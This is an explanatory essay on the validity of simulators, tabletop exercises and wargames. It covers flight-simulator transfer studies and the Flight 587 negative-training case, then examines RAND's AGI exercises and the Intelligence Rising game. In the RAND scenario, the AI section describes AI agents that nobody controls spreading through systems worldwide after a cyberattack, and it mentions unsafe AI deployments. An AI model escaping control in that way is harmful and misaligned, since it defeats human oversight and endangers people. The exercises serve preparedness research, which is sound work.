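# Simulations, tabletop exercises and wargames as practice when real outcomes are unavailable

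## What are simulators, tabletop exercises and wargames, and what does it mean to practise on them?

Simulators, tabletop exercises and wargames let people practise for situations that are too dangerous, expensive or rare to practise in directly. Airlines, hospitals, armies and emergency agencies all use them. In each, a person makes a decision, gets a response, and is meant to do better next time. The three differ greatly in where the response comes from.

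When an engine fails in a flight simulator, the pilot presses a rudder pedal and the simulated aircraft turns its nose by an amount calculated from a mathematical model. Engineers have compared that model with measurements from the real aircraft, and an examiner can later watch the pilot fly the real one.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by RAND, an American policy research organisation. A government official plays a member of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the US President in a crisis. A cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. The players argue about who did it and what to recommend. After a week of game time, a briefer tells them that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls and that are now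 spreading through computer systems worldwide. The official has acted and watched events move on, but the RAND team wrote that second week before the players sat down, and nobody could have compared it with a real one because no such week has happened.

### The devices and the games

A simulator is a device or program that responds to a trainee's actions as the real system should. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants, usually in assigned roles, decide how to respond to a fictional crisis. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a basic version in which the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced version, the players receive scripted messages that change the situation as they go.

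Role-play is the part of an exercise in which someone makes decisions as the holder of a role would. It can involve little acting. Players in RAND's games represent the interests of their assigned office but need not imitate anyone who has held it.

*Forging Wargamers* (Bae, 2022) reports continuing heated debates over the term "wargame". A common starting point is the definition by Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*. Rubel (2006) adopts it in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. Perla defines a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that "does not involve the activities of actual military forces", and in which the course of events both shapes and depends on "the decisions made by players representing the opposing sides". Rubel points out that this excludes a computer program that fights out a battle without human players. Strictly speaking, the RAND exercise is not a wargame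 either, because no player takes the side of the AI agents and the second turn arrives whatever the players chose in the first. (RAND, like many others, uses "exercise" and "game" for the same events.) Perla's 2016 definition is wider. It covers competition as well as conflict and no longer mentions opposing sides, but it still requires that people respond to the consequences of their own decisions. Where these differences do not matter, "exercise" is a convenient word for tabletop exercises, wargames and role-plays together.

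The modern wargame goes back to *Kriegsspiel*, which Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed in the early nineteenth century and the Prussian army adopted. During the Cold War, American officers and officials played through crises and campaigns against the Soviet Union, and the US Naval War College held its Global War Game every year from 1979 until 2001. Exercises about advanced AI date only from the late 2010s, but their number has grown quickly. In the RAND series, for example, Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. All nine scenarios concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that roughly means AI able to do any intellectual task a person can.

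In all of these, somebody or something has to decide what happens after the players act, which is called adjudication. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the Naval War College, separates games that run strictly on rules from games that umpires run. Under strict rules, the rules determine the course of the game, including who detects whom, and a table or a die decides the result of the fighting. Umpires have more freedom. They may know that the sponsor needs a certain situation to arise by the afternoon, and work backwards from it to a plausible story of how the players' moves produced it.

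A game's rules can also produce misleading results. In a board game at the college, a weak Red force scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die. Red rolled five hits in a row and wrecked a larger Blue fleet. The probability of that is one fifth to the fifth power, or about three in ten thousand. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player complained, and Rubel thinks he had a point. The dice represented everything about a battle that the designers had not modelled, but the chance of all those real factors favouring Red is probably much smaller than the chance of five lucky rolls. Over a thousand repetitions, one such result would barely affect the average, but organisers run most wargames only once. A game artefact is a result, like this one, that comes from a defect or a convenience of the game rather than from anything in the world it represents. Wrong weapons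 tables and bored players can also produce artefacts.

Play is followed by a debrief, a structured review that many organisations call an after-action review. (FEMA uses "debrief" for a meeting of the planners and calls the players' own review a "hot wash".) The pilot's practice and the official's differ most visibly in the debrief. The pilot's instructor can compare her recorded pedal movements with what the aircraft needed. At the end of RAND's second turn, the facilitator has the players look back at their first decisions in light of later events that the scenario's writers made up.

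### Ground truth, validation and transfer

The instructor has ground truth, the real outcome against which people can check a simulation or a judgment, but the facilitator does not. Validation depends on ground truth because it means showing that a simulation matches the real thing closely enough for a stated use. Rubel quotes a definition from simulation engineering that ties the required accuracy to the model's intended application. Harris, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments*, a review of training in virtual reality, likewise judge a simulation against its learning objectives and the people it is meant for. The same simulated cockpit could be valid for rehearsing a checklist but not for practising a crosswind landing.

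Emergency planners use "validate" differently. FEMA lists validating plans and procedures among the purposes of a tabletop exercise, meaning that people walk through a plan and look for holes in it. This tests the plan against the scenario but assumes the scenario is sound. An agency can therefore validate its plan with an exercise that nobody has validated in the other sense.

Transfer is the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another, and Harris and colleagues treat it as the final test of any training simulation. They describe two old accounts of how it works. In the first, from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, skill carries over to the extent that the two settings share the same cues and responses. In the second, from Charles Judd, shared principles are enough, even if the settings look different. Pilots can rely on the first kind of transfer because the simulator's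 pedals are in the same place as the aircraft's. Officials mostly cannot, since a real AI crisis is unlikely to repeat the details of a fictional one. They would have to learn something more general, and Harris and colleagues note that transfer between loosely related domains is notoriously hard to achieve. Practice can also make performance worse, which is called negative transfer. For example, a pilot who has trained on pedals that are stiffer than the aircraft's may push too hard in flight.

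### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real thing. A simulation can be close in one respect and far off in another, so researchers commonly distinguish three kinds of fidelity, a division later writers trace to *From Gaming to Training* (Alexander, Brunyé and colleagues, 2005), a review of military training on personal computers. Physical fidelity is how closely the simulation matches the look, sound and feel of the real thing, such as having the right switches in the right places. Functional fidelity is whether the simulated system responds to the trainee's actions as the real one would. Psychological fidelity is how closely the demands on the trainee match those of the real task, including what she has to notice and decide, how fast, and under how much stress.

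Sources use these labels differently. StatPearls, a medical reference work, ties psychological fidelity to emotion and to whether the participant reacts as if the experience were real. Harris and colleagues treat emotion as a separate category, add another for bodily movement, and count some of the behaviour of simulated objects as physical fidelity. The underlying distinction is still useful because people tend to judge a simulation by its looks. Harris and colleagues give the example of a study of how people catch a ball. The ball does not need to look realistic, but its motion and apparent depth must be right, or the participants are not doing the task.

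The same mistake has affected what institutions buy. In answering questions about helicopter simulator requirements, the US Army Research Institute reported no scientific support for the army's prevailing belief that a simulator must replicate the aircraft to train well. In medicine, *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* urges educators to focus less on whether a simulator resembles a patient and more on whether it works like the clinical situation. Users' impression that a simulation is realistic is called face validity. Harris and colleagues accept that it helps win trainees over and that a simulation without it may go unused, but they think it probably doesn't correlate with learning, so how convincing a simulation seems doesn't show how well it trains people.

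A tabletop exercise about AI achieves the three kinds of fidelity to different degrees. Physical fidelity is easy, since real crisis meetings also consist of officials around a table with incomplete briefings. Psychological fidelity is partial. The arguments and time pressure can be genuine, but the fear is not, and Rubel cites Admiral Arleigh Burke's view that nobody can reproduce the strain on a commander who has to decide in combat. Functional fidelity is the hardest to establish. If the players advise the President to shut down infected power systems, the scenario's designers have to decide whether that would stop the agents or only black out the hospitals. Their answer may be thoughtful, but they have no measurements to check it against. A participant who says afterwards that the exercise felt real is mostly describing its physical and psychological fidelity.

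### Three uses of an exercise

Organisers hold exercises to train the players, to find something out, to persuade people of an idea, or to acquaint them with each other. They often claim more than one of these purposes for the same event. Smith and colleagues present their four runs as research. Notetakers recorded which judgments the discussion depended on and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had, and analysts compared the notes. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a short page about the same series, presents the games as preparation that helps policymakers and others refine their decisions in a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France where fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played Cabinet members in an AI-enabled cyber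 crisis. The sessions were meant to help the officials engage with the risks, and the officials' priorities then became the published findings.

One exercise can reasonably be used for training, research and persuasion, but success at one is not evidence of success at another. Training has worked if the players later perform better than they would have without it. Research has worked if the game's findings are true outside the game. Persuasion has worked if people changed their minds, even if they adopted a bad idea.

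Rubel's cases show that a game can teach or persuade without producing a valid finding. An umpire who steers a classroom game towards an instructive predicament may teach the students a good deal, but the outcome cannot show who would win a real battle. In the Global War Game of 2000, players had to make decisions quickly to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small cell of experts stood in for the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, quickly approved aggressive action. Blue struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the post-game judgment strongly favoured fast, networked command. The game apparently succeeded as persuasion, but Rubel, who observed it, considers the finding invalid because the game represented a government's decision to go to war so unrealistically.

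Writers on wargaming sometimes fail to distinguish between its uses. Rubel calls every wargame a method of research, whatever its organisers want from it, while James Sterrett, in the foreword to Bae's book, calls every wargame educational, because players learn from experience. Both claims are true in the weak sense that players come away with a new belief. Rubel adds that the real question is whether that belief is valid and useful.

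Some of what players learn in a game is plainly true outside it. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster and could not just expect it to arrive. Rubel regards this as solid, unconditional knowledge. The requirement existed outside the game, so nobody had to invent it. He makes a similar point about games in which staffs in separate rooms pass orders and reports to each other, because the communication is real even though the war is simulated. An AI exercise can also reveal facts about a real government, such as that its officials have no plan for disconnecting a data centre.

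The harder part is everything that depends on how the crisis would change in response to people's decisions. Girven describes the goal of the RAND series as "not prediction but preparedness", and most people who run exercises would say something similar. Rubel agrees that a wargame can never truly predict, because war depends on too many accidents. But he argues that knowledge is useful to a decision-maker only if it indicates what leads to what, and that it is predictive to that extent. On this view, preparing people also requires some prediction. Anyone who prepares an official to cut off infected systems early is assuming that doing so would help.

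Exercises are also most attractive where such assumptions are hardest to check. Rubel borrows a scale from John Hanley, who wrote a dissertation on wargaming, that ranks problems by how much people don't know about them. Near the bottom are problems like searching for a submarine, where the searchers can calculate the odds of finding it in each patch of ocean. At the top are problems whose elements people understand too poorly to calculate anything, and Hanley considers wargaming the appropriate tool for these. Smith and colleagues give much the same reason for using games to study AGI, which they say does not yet exist and whose definition experts still dispute. A pilot's practice is based on an aircraft that somebody has already flown, but in these games somebody has to invent how the world responds, which leaves open what the practice can teach.

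## How do we know that flight simulator practice transfers to real flight?

An airline pilot's first flight in a new type of aircraft can have paying passengers on board. Bürki-Cohen and Go describe this practice, called zero-flight-time training, in *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots*. The airline trains and tests the pilot entirely in a simulator, and she first handles the real aircraft under supervision on a working flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees American aviation, long let airlines use simulators to supplement training in the aircraft but not to replace it. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) dates the change in policy to 1980, when better simulators led the agency to expand their use.

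The case for trusting a flight simulator depends on two checks. Engineers compare the device with the aircraft, and researchers compare people who have practised on the device with people who have not. Neither check can replace the other, because pilots can learn well on a device that differs noticeably from the aircraft and can learn something dangerous on one that matches it closely.

### Comparing the device with the aircraft

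The 2006 document introduced Part 60 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the rule that governs the first check in the United States. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition. (The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes similar criteria for other countries' regulators in its Doc 9625.) A simulator's sponsor, usually an airline or a training centre, has to give the FAA flight-test data from the aircraft's manufacturer. Testers then reproduce the recorded manoeuvres in the simulator and compare its response with the aircraft's. Bürki-Cohen and Go ran a small version of this test every morning of their experiment. They fed the simulator a fixed series of control inputs for an approach and landing, and compared its response with data from the airplane.

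A long table in the Federal Register (2016) sets out how closely a simulator must match the real aircraft. In one take-off test, the simulated engine must fail within one knot of the speed at which the real engine failed. The speed matters because a failed engine makes the aircraft pull to one side, and the rudder that corrects this has less effect when the aircraft is slow. FAA guidance from before Part 60 also recommended that a Level D simulator, the highest grade, respond within 150 milliseconds of a control input. The Level D simulator in Bürki-Cohen and Go's experiment took 60 milliseconds to move, 80 to change its instruments and typically 100 to 120 to change the view outside. The current rule also requires the white lights along the simulated runway's edge to be visible from five miles away. If a real airport opens a new runway, the sponsor normally has 90 days to add it to the simulated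 airport.

The rule also requires a pilot's judgment, because measurements alone are not enough. A pilot qualified on the aircraft flies a list of tasks in the simulator, and the sponsor then signs a statement that the simulator performs and handles like the aircraft "within the normal operating envelope", the range of speeds, angles and loads in which the aircraft ordinarily flies. Test pilots have collected less data outside this range, partly because collecting it is dangerous. Sponsors may fill gaps with predicted data or data from engineering simulations if the FAA accepts them, so some of the evidence for a simulator can come from another model.

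### Comparing trained pilots with untrained ones

Researchers test whether simulator practice transfers to real flight with a design that Cross, in *Training Effectiveness Assessment*, calls the classic transfer-of-training method. A control group trains only in the aircraft, while other groups first get different amounts of simulator time. Every group trains in the aircraft until it reaches the same standard, and the researchers count the flight hours each group needed. This test is necessary because a close match between simulator and aircraft does not show that anyone learns from the simulator.

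The usual summary of the result is the cumulative transfer effectiveness ratio:

*(control group's flight hours − trained group's flight hours) ÷ trained group's simulator hours*

A ratio of 1 means that each hour in the simulator replaced one hour in the air. A ratio of 0 means that the practice saved no flying time, and a ratio below 0, called negative transfer, means that the simulator group needed more flying time than the group without practice. The ratio can exceed 1 because a simulator can fit more practice into an hour. A student practising landings in an aircraft has to fly round the airfield between attempts, while a simulator instructor can return her immediately to the final approach.

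This ratio averages over all the simulator hours, so it can hide the point at which more practice stops helping. The incremental ratio instead compares two groups with neighbouring amounts of simulator practice. It is the number of extra flight hours saved by the group with more practice, divided by that group's extra simulator hours.

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured both ratios on a private pilot course at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students with no previous flight instruction to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a simple ground trainer, alongside lessons in a Piper Cherokee, a small single-engine aircraft. Instructors could choose what to practise in the trainer and when. They put each student forward for the final flight check as soon as they expected the student to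 pass.

| Hours in trainer | Students who passed | Average flight hours to pass | Cumulative ratio | Incremental ratio | Cost per student who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 of 20 | 45.42 | – | – | $999 |
| 3 | 13 of 14 | 40.26 | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 9 of 14 | 38.62 | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 10 of 17 | 37.93 | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

The first three hours in the trainer saved 5.16 hours in the air, or 1.72 per trainer hour. The next four saved another 1.64, or 0.41 per trainer hour, and the last four saved 0.69, or 0.17 per trainer hour. At that last rate, a student needed almost six hours in the trainer to avoid one hour of flying.

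Whether that is worthwhile depends on prices. With an instructor, an hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the Cherokee cost $22, so another hour in the trainer paid for itself only if it saved at least 16/22 of a flight hour, or about 0.73. On the curve that Povenmire and Roscoe drew through their results, the savings from each additional hour fell below this point between the fourth and fifth hour. The last column of the table, which multiplies their hours by their prices, is consistent with this. Of the four amounts they tried, three hours cost the least, and eleven hours cost slightly more than using no trainer. The cumulative ratio alone could mislead a flight school, because at seven hours it was 0.97, well above 0.73, although most of the last four hours had lost money.

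The break-even point is much lower for an expensive aircraft. Cross reports that the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter costs $1,424 an hour to fly, while its simulator costs $338 an hour. At those prices, an hour in the simulator needs to save only about a quarter of a flight hour to pay for itself, so a simulator with modest transfer can still be a good purchase.

The experiment's averages include only the students who passed. That excludes 7 of the 17 students in the 11-hour group but almost none in the 3-hour group. If the trainer affected which students passed, the groups being compared were no longer alike, which could account for some of the apparent saving. Povenmire and Roscoe found that differences in pass rates this large would arise by chance almost half the time, so they aren't evidence of such an effect, but with groups this small a real effect could easily go undetected.

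The control group's average also depends on a few slow learners. Three of its students needed more than the course's 50-hour maximum. The researchers let them continue because they had not used the trainer, and all three passed. Excluding them would lower the control average to about 43.7 hours and reduce the saving from the first three trainer hours to 3.4 hours, down from 5.2. Keeping them is probably fairer, but the difference shows how much a ratio based on 14 people can change.

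A more serious limit is that students' total hours depended partly on the course schedule. Introducing all the procedures took about 25 hours, even for quick students, and slow students tended to get their final check when the semester ended. Both effects narrowed the spread of students' totals, which made the differences between groups look more reliable than they were. Povenmire and Roscoe tried a second measure. They fitted a straight line to each student's scores on successive flight checks and worked out when the line crossed the standard of an average successful final check. The savings were similar, at 4.59, 6.22 and 7.19 hours for the three groups. But individual students varied far more on this measure, and differences that large between groups would arise by chance about 29 times in 100, compared with about 1 in 700 for the first measure. Because the two measures agreed so closely,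 Povenmire and Roscoe had little doubt that the pattern would recur. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, since both measures came from the same students. It is quite believable that early simulator hours save more than later ones, and Cross calls the relationship well established, but the ratios are imprecise.

Transfer ratios also depend on how instructors use the device and on the course. In a similar experiment in 1969, Povenmire and Roscoe found that 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11.0 flight hours; the comparable figure in the later study was 7.2. The difference could be due to chance. But in 1969 the trainers were new and the instructors liked them, and by the second experiment the machines often broke down and the instructors had lost patience. Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that this had reduced the training benefit.

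### Motion and the value of a closer match

Motion is a good test of whether transfer depends mainly on physical realism, because it is expensive and pilots can feel it. Airline simulators usually stand on six powered legs that tilt and shift the cockpit. In theory, this should help most in a sudden emergency, such as an engine failure on take-off in fog, when a pilot may feel the aircraft lurch before she can see it turn. Experts at a meeting of the FAA and the industry agreed that motion should give this early warning, but conceded that they had no scientific evidence that it affected transfer to the aircraft.

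Bürki-Cohen and Go tested newly hired airline pilots who had never flown the simulated aircraft, a Boeing 717. One group trained with the simulator's motion system on and the other with it off. Both groups practised an engine failure on take-off and a landing approach on one engine in shifting winds, then did the same tasks with the motion on. Researchers call this a quasi-transfer design because a simulator replaces the aircraft in the final test.

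During training, the pilots with motion pressed the rudder pedal 0.47 seconds sooner after the engine failed, although this difference just missed the usual threshold of statistical reliability. In the final test, the pilots who had trained without motion could feel the failure and reacted as quickly as the others, so they had not needed to practise with that cue to use it. The experiment would have detected a difference of 0.38 seconds most of the time. A few smaller differences persisted. Pilots trained with motion held their airspeed 1.3 knots closer to the target after the engine failure, while those trained without it kept the pedals steadier on the approach.

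In *Transfer of Training from a Full-Flight Simulator vs. a High Level Flight*, Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go later compared a full-motion simulator with a cheaper device whose seat moves up and down and vibrates. They analysed 20 inexperienced pilots trained on each. On one of the training landings, the moving-seat group was descending 144 feet per minute faster at touchdown, which suggests that full motion helped the other group judge their descent. But this difference also disappeared in the final test, when everyone flew the full-motion simulator. The paper reports no differences in that test in how precisely the groups flew or how hard they worked the controls.

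These results show that a cue can help people perform a task without being necessary for learning it, but they show less clearly that motion makes no difference to flying a real aircraft. A simulator can tilt and jolt, but it cannot keep accelerating sideways as an aircraft can. Bürki-Cohen and Go report that in their first experiment, on an earlier simulator, the motion for an engine failure was rather weak, as it was in many of the other simulators they checked. In a second experiment they strengthened the sideways and vertical motion of a Boeing 747 simulator, and again found no training benefit. If even the improved motion was a poor copy of the aircraft's, these studies could establish only that pilots do not need a motion platform to learn to fly a simulator that has one. It is somewhat reassuring that all the pilots in Sparko and colleagues' programme, including those from the moving-seat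 device, went on to pass a qualification flight in the real aircraft, but a pass-or-fail result would miss small differences between the groups.

The wider literature has the same gap. Neal, Fussell and Hampton (2020), in *Research Recommendations from the Airplane Simulation Transfer Literature*, found 26 studies of transfer in airplane training published since 2004, only 10 of which tested the pilots in a real aircraft. They also summarise a review by Carretta and Dunlap of military studies from 1986 to 1997. Several of those studies suggested that useful transfer might not require high fidelity, but Carretta and Dunlap complained that too few tests used real aircraft and that many researchers did not describe their simulators properly. The review agrees with what the Army Research Institute reported about helicopter simulators. It is a reason to ask which simulator features a particular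 task needs, but it does not show that fidelity is unimportant.

Cross's work on helicopters shows that even expert pilots can do badly in a simulator that lacks features the task needs. He describes a test that reverses the usual order by putting pilots who are already expert in the aircraft into the simulator. If the two demand the same skills, the experts should do well at once. Fifteen highly experienced instructors on the AH-1, an army attack helicopter, tried emergency landings in its simulator. Most of them performed the standard autorotation, a landing without engine power, very well in the real helicopter. In the simulator, none scored above 1 out of 7 on this manoeuvre, and a 1 meant a crash or something similarly unacceptable. All fifteen blamed a picture that blurred near the ground, and most also said that the controls responded unrealistically. Cross doesn't think this proves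 that the simulator trains badly, but he thinks anyone who looks at the results would worry about negative transfer.

He also points out that researchers cannot measure how well training transfers to a manoeuvre that is too dangerous to perform in the aircraft, and a better simulator would not change this. For example, they would not switch off both engines of a helicopter, or fly it into severe wind shear, to see whether the simulator group copes better. Even in aviation, then, the second check is missing for some of the emergencies that simulators are most useful for practising. For these, an airline has to rely on the match between the simulator and the aircraft, tests in other simulators, and the findings of accident investigations.

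### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, shortly after leaving New York, an American Airlines Airbus A300-600 flew into wake turbulence, the spinning air behind another aircraft. The first officer responded with large movements of the rudder pedals, which put more load on the vertical tail fin than it was built to bear, and the fin broke off. All 260 people aboard and 5 on the ground died.

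The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), examines how American Airlines had trained its pilots to recover from upsets. A review of accidents from 1987 to 1996 had found that loss of control was the leading cause of crashes among large airliners, whose pilots generally had no training in upset recovery. American responded by creating the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program. This was a reasonable response, and the airline invited manufacturers and the FAA to comment on the course.

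In one simulator exercise, the instructor told the pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet and warned them about its wake. When he pressed a button, the simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way, then past 90 degrees the other way. The pilot's rudder and roll controls had no effect until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed, and their effect then returned over 1.3 seconds. By then the aircraft was rolling so fast that it would reach at least 90 degrees whatever the pilot did.

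The bank angle in the exercise was much steeper than any reported in the real wake encounters that NTSB investigators found. They searched a national database for reports of large airliners caught in another aircraft's wake and found only a few from 1988 to 1999. The pilots usually estimated their greatest bank at 30 degrees or less, and never at more than 60. These figures are rough because pilots submit the reports voluntarily and estimate the angles themselves.

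The exercise could mislead a pilot in two ways. It presented wake turbulence as something that can turn an A300 on its side, which would make an aggressive response seem sensible. And because the simulator's controls did nothing at first, a pilot may have learned to make large inputs and hold them, whereas the rudder of a real A300 would have responded at once. The NTSB found that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of wake turbulence and taught him ways of using the controls whose effect in flight would be "potentially surprising and confusing". A presentation to the NTSB board used the term "negative training". The classroom part of the course reinforced these lessons by emphasizing the rudder. A training booklet from January 1997 said in capital letters that the rudder becomes the most effective control for rolling the aircraft when the wings meet the air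 at a steep angle. Manufacturers objected to this emphasis, and later that year American added the word "coordinated" before "rudder".

The official investigation named a simulator-based training course as a contributing factor in the crash, which killed 265 people, but how much the course contributed is uncertain. The first officer went through its simulator sessions four times between 1997 and 2000. The Board worded its finding about the training as a possibility, and it also found that he tended to overreact to wake turbulence. Many other American pilots took the same course without breaking an aircraft. The design of the A300's rudder system also contributed, and the Board's members disagreed about the order of blame. According to a letter from the NTSB, the staff's draft listed the training ahead of the rudder design, but the final report put the rudder first, over the votes of two members.

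The mistake in American's exercise was the simulated event that rolled the aircraft; the evidence does not establish that the simulator itself was bad. While American was developing the course, a chief test pilot from McDonnell Douglas had worried about using simulation beyond the range of valid data. American's manager of simulation engineering told investigators that the manoeuvres had stayed within that range and that the airline had not altered the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables. If he was right, the simulated A300 may have moved much as a real one would have from the same position. Engineers had checked the aircraft's responses against flight tests, but a programmed button produced the roll behind the heavy jet and the unresponsive controls. The database reports could have exposed the problem before the accident if someone had compared them with the exercise.

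### The range that the tests cover

After the crash, American changed the exercise. The instructor now puts the simulated aircraft into an upset and freezes it there so that the pilot can study the situation before recovering. Instructors no longer say that a heavy jet caused the upset, so pilots still practise the recovery but aren't taught anything about how wake turbulence affects an airliner. The airline also began teaching pilots in the classroom how sensitive the rudder pedals are, and warned them to use little rudder, if any.

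Before the accident, American had not taught full stalls, in which the wings lose much of their lift, because its simulators could not reproduce them. In 2016, following NTSB recommendations and a 2010 act of Congress, the FAA issued a rule extending simulator evaluation to full-stall training. It covers how to model the aircraft's behaviour beyond the angle at which it stalls, and how to validate that model with flight-test data. The full-stall test is compulsory only for simulators that will be used to teach full stalls. The corrected table in the Federal Register also adds upset recovery to the tasks evaluators test. It defines an upset as a nose more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, or a bank of more than 45 degrees, and requires the manoeuvres to stay within the simulator's "validation envelope".

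Engineers can vouch for a simulator's accuracy only in the conditions where they have compared it with the aircraft. Outside those conditions, it still responds smoothly and convincingly, and the pilot cannot feel when it has gone beyond the data. The studies of trained people also cover limited conditions. Povenmire and Roscoe's ratios apply to beginners in a light aircraft, and the motion studies to a handful of manoeuvres. Approval of a device for one kind of training does not automatically carry over to another. Under the current rule, the FAA can assess whether a simulator reproduces a particular training activity, such as part of a scripted flight, accurately enough, and will not approve the simulator for that activity if it does not.

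## How do AI exercises produce the outcomes that players see?

Engineers can check a flight simulator's responses against flight tests, but nobody has such tests for a race to build advanced AI. Outcomes in AI exercises come from a script, other players' choices, dice, and the judgment of the facilitator who runs the session. How much each contributes varies widely. In some exercises the players' decisions can lead to a treaty or a nuclear war, while in others the second turn is the same whatever they decide in the first.

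All the exercises also need assumptions about AI itself, such as how fast it improves, how likely a powerful system is to be safe, and what an unsafe one could do. Players cannot easily correct these assumptions from experience, as a former official might when objecting that no President would accept a certain plan, because none of them has dealt with a superhuman AI.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the early version, in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they thought of. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers, so the results depended heavily on one person's understanding of the world. In one game, three players took the roles of the presidents of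 the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public supported by a universal basic income, and 10,000 people due to arrive in a small Chinese city on Mars.

The designers then added fixed roles, resources and rules. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), this made the game more consistent and reduced the expertise facilitators needed. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games lasted four to five hours on average.

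Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the game. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams first negotiate. Then each team commits to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. A policy action can be almost anything, such as blockading Taiwan or opening research centres in Africa, and the team can keep it secret. The facilitator works out the combined results of the actions and narrates what has changed.

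Rules and scores determine some of the outcomes. Each team has a budget and ratings for military, cyber and "soft" power, which affect whether its actions succeed. For example, a team that tries to steal a rival's research does better with more cyber power, but the result still depends on a die roll. Research follows a technology tree, a chart that shows which advances must come before others. In the 2020 version, players rolled one die for each unit of scientific talent they assigned to a project. The later tree has two branches, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. "Radically transformative AI" is at the top, and the designers compare its effect on society to that of farming and the steam engine.

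New technology also creates "concerns", the game's term for harms that players can try to reduce. If they don't, a shared score for global stability falls. The score starts at 7 out of 10, and in one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. There is an American election every second turn. The facilitator considers circumstances such as unemployment and foreign interference, then rolls a die to decide the result.

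A game usually ends when at least one team builds radically transformative AI. Each team that deploys such a system rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, and if any system is unsafe, the closing story goes badly for the whole world. Companies can research safety technologies beforehand, but those racing to the top of the technology tree tend to ignore them until the last moment or try to get governments to pay for them. Even if all the states sign and keep an agreement to wait until a system's safety is verified, the ending typically still requires a roll.

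The fate of the world in the game therefore depends on an assumed probability that an advanced AI is safe. Facilitators also differed slightly in how they decided whether the AI was safe, so two groups could make the same decisions and see different endings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that leaving humanity's survival to a roll of the dice is "something that we should all find unacceptable". The game is weak evidence for this view, though the view is reasonable when applied to the real world. As in the Naval War College's board game, the die represents whatever the designers could not model. They used it because they don't know whether safety methods will work, and they could be just as uncertain about methods that later turn out to work very well.

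The players' choices are more informative, because the players made them themselves. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events in the games. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually broke it. Some groups did pause development before reaching the top of the tree, and this often averted a catastrophe. But no team that had radically transformative AI ever delayed deploying it over safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

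That last result is striking because many of these players already knew about AI safety and argued for it during the game. It may show that competition strongly affects even people who understand the risks. Another possible explanation is that deploying an unsafe system in a game harms nobody, and after more than four hours most players probably want to see how the story ends. The facilitators' observations fit either explanation.

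Other patterns come partly from the facilitators' rulings. An American team that wanted to nationalise an AI company had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report as one finding that nationalisation is easier in China. This is very likely true of the two countries, but the facilitators knew it before the exercise began.

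The games can also show only how their players imagine governments and companies. Five of the 43 took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members are concerned about AI risk. Existing groups, including seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses and four AI companies, arranged to play the other 38. Just under half of the games were in Britain, and at least 39 included someone who worked on AI or its governance or was training to do so. The players were mostly American and European, and many were much less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. They still portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and as steadier in its policy.

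Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it is unclear whether players who portray a role confidently also portray it accurately. They noticed that even Americans had difficulty switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. If Americans struggle to imitate their own politicians, a British student's idea of what Beijing would do in 2030 deserves little weight.

### A pace chosen for effect

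The game assumes fast technical progress in AI, an assumption that can now be compared with some real events. In 2020, Avin and colleagues described it as a limitation. They had sped up progress partly because role-play works best for large, uncertain changes and partly to make the game more dramatic. They also did not think anyone could realistically play the politics of 2050 or 2100, so if AI was to transform the world during a game, it had to do so while today's governments and companies were still recognisable. They stressed in every debrief that the timeline was biased towards fast progress.

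In 2024, the designers wrote that the game's pace had been faster than their own median estimates of real AI progress. They wanted players to consider that AI might advance faster than expected, but did not mean to convince anyone that the game's timeline was accurate. "To our chagrin", they wrote, the sped-up rate had turned out to be more accurate than their estimates.

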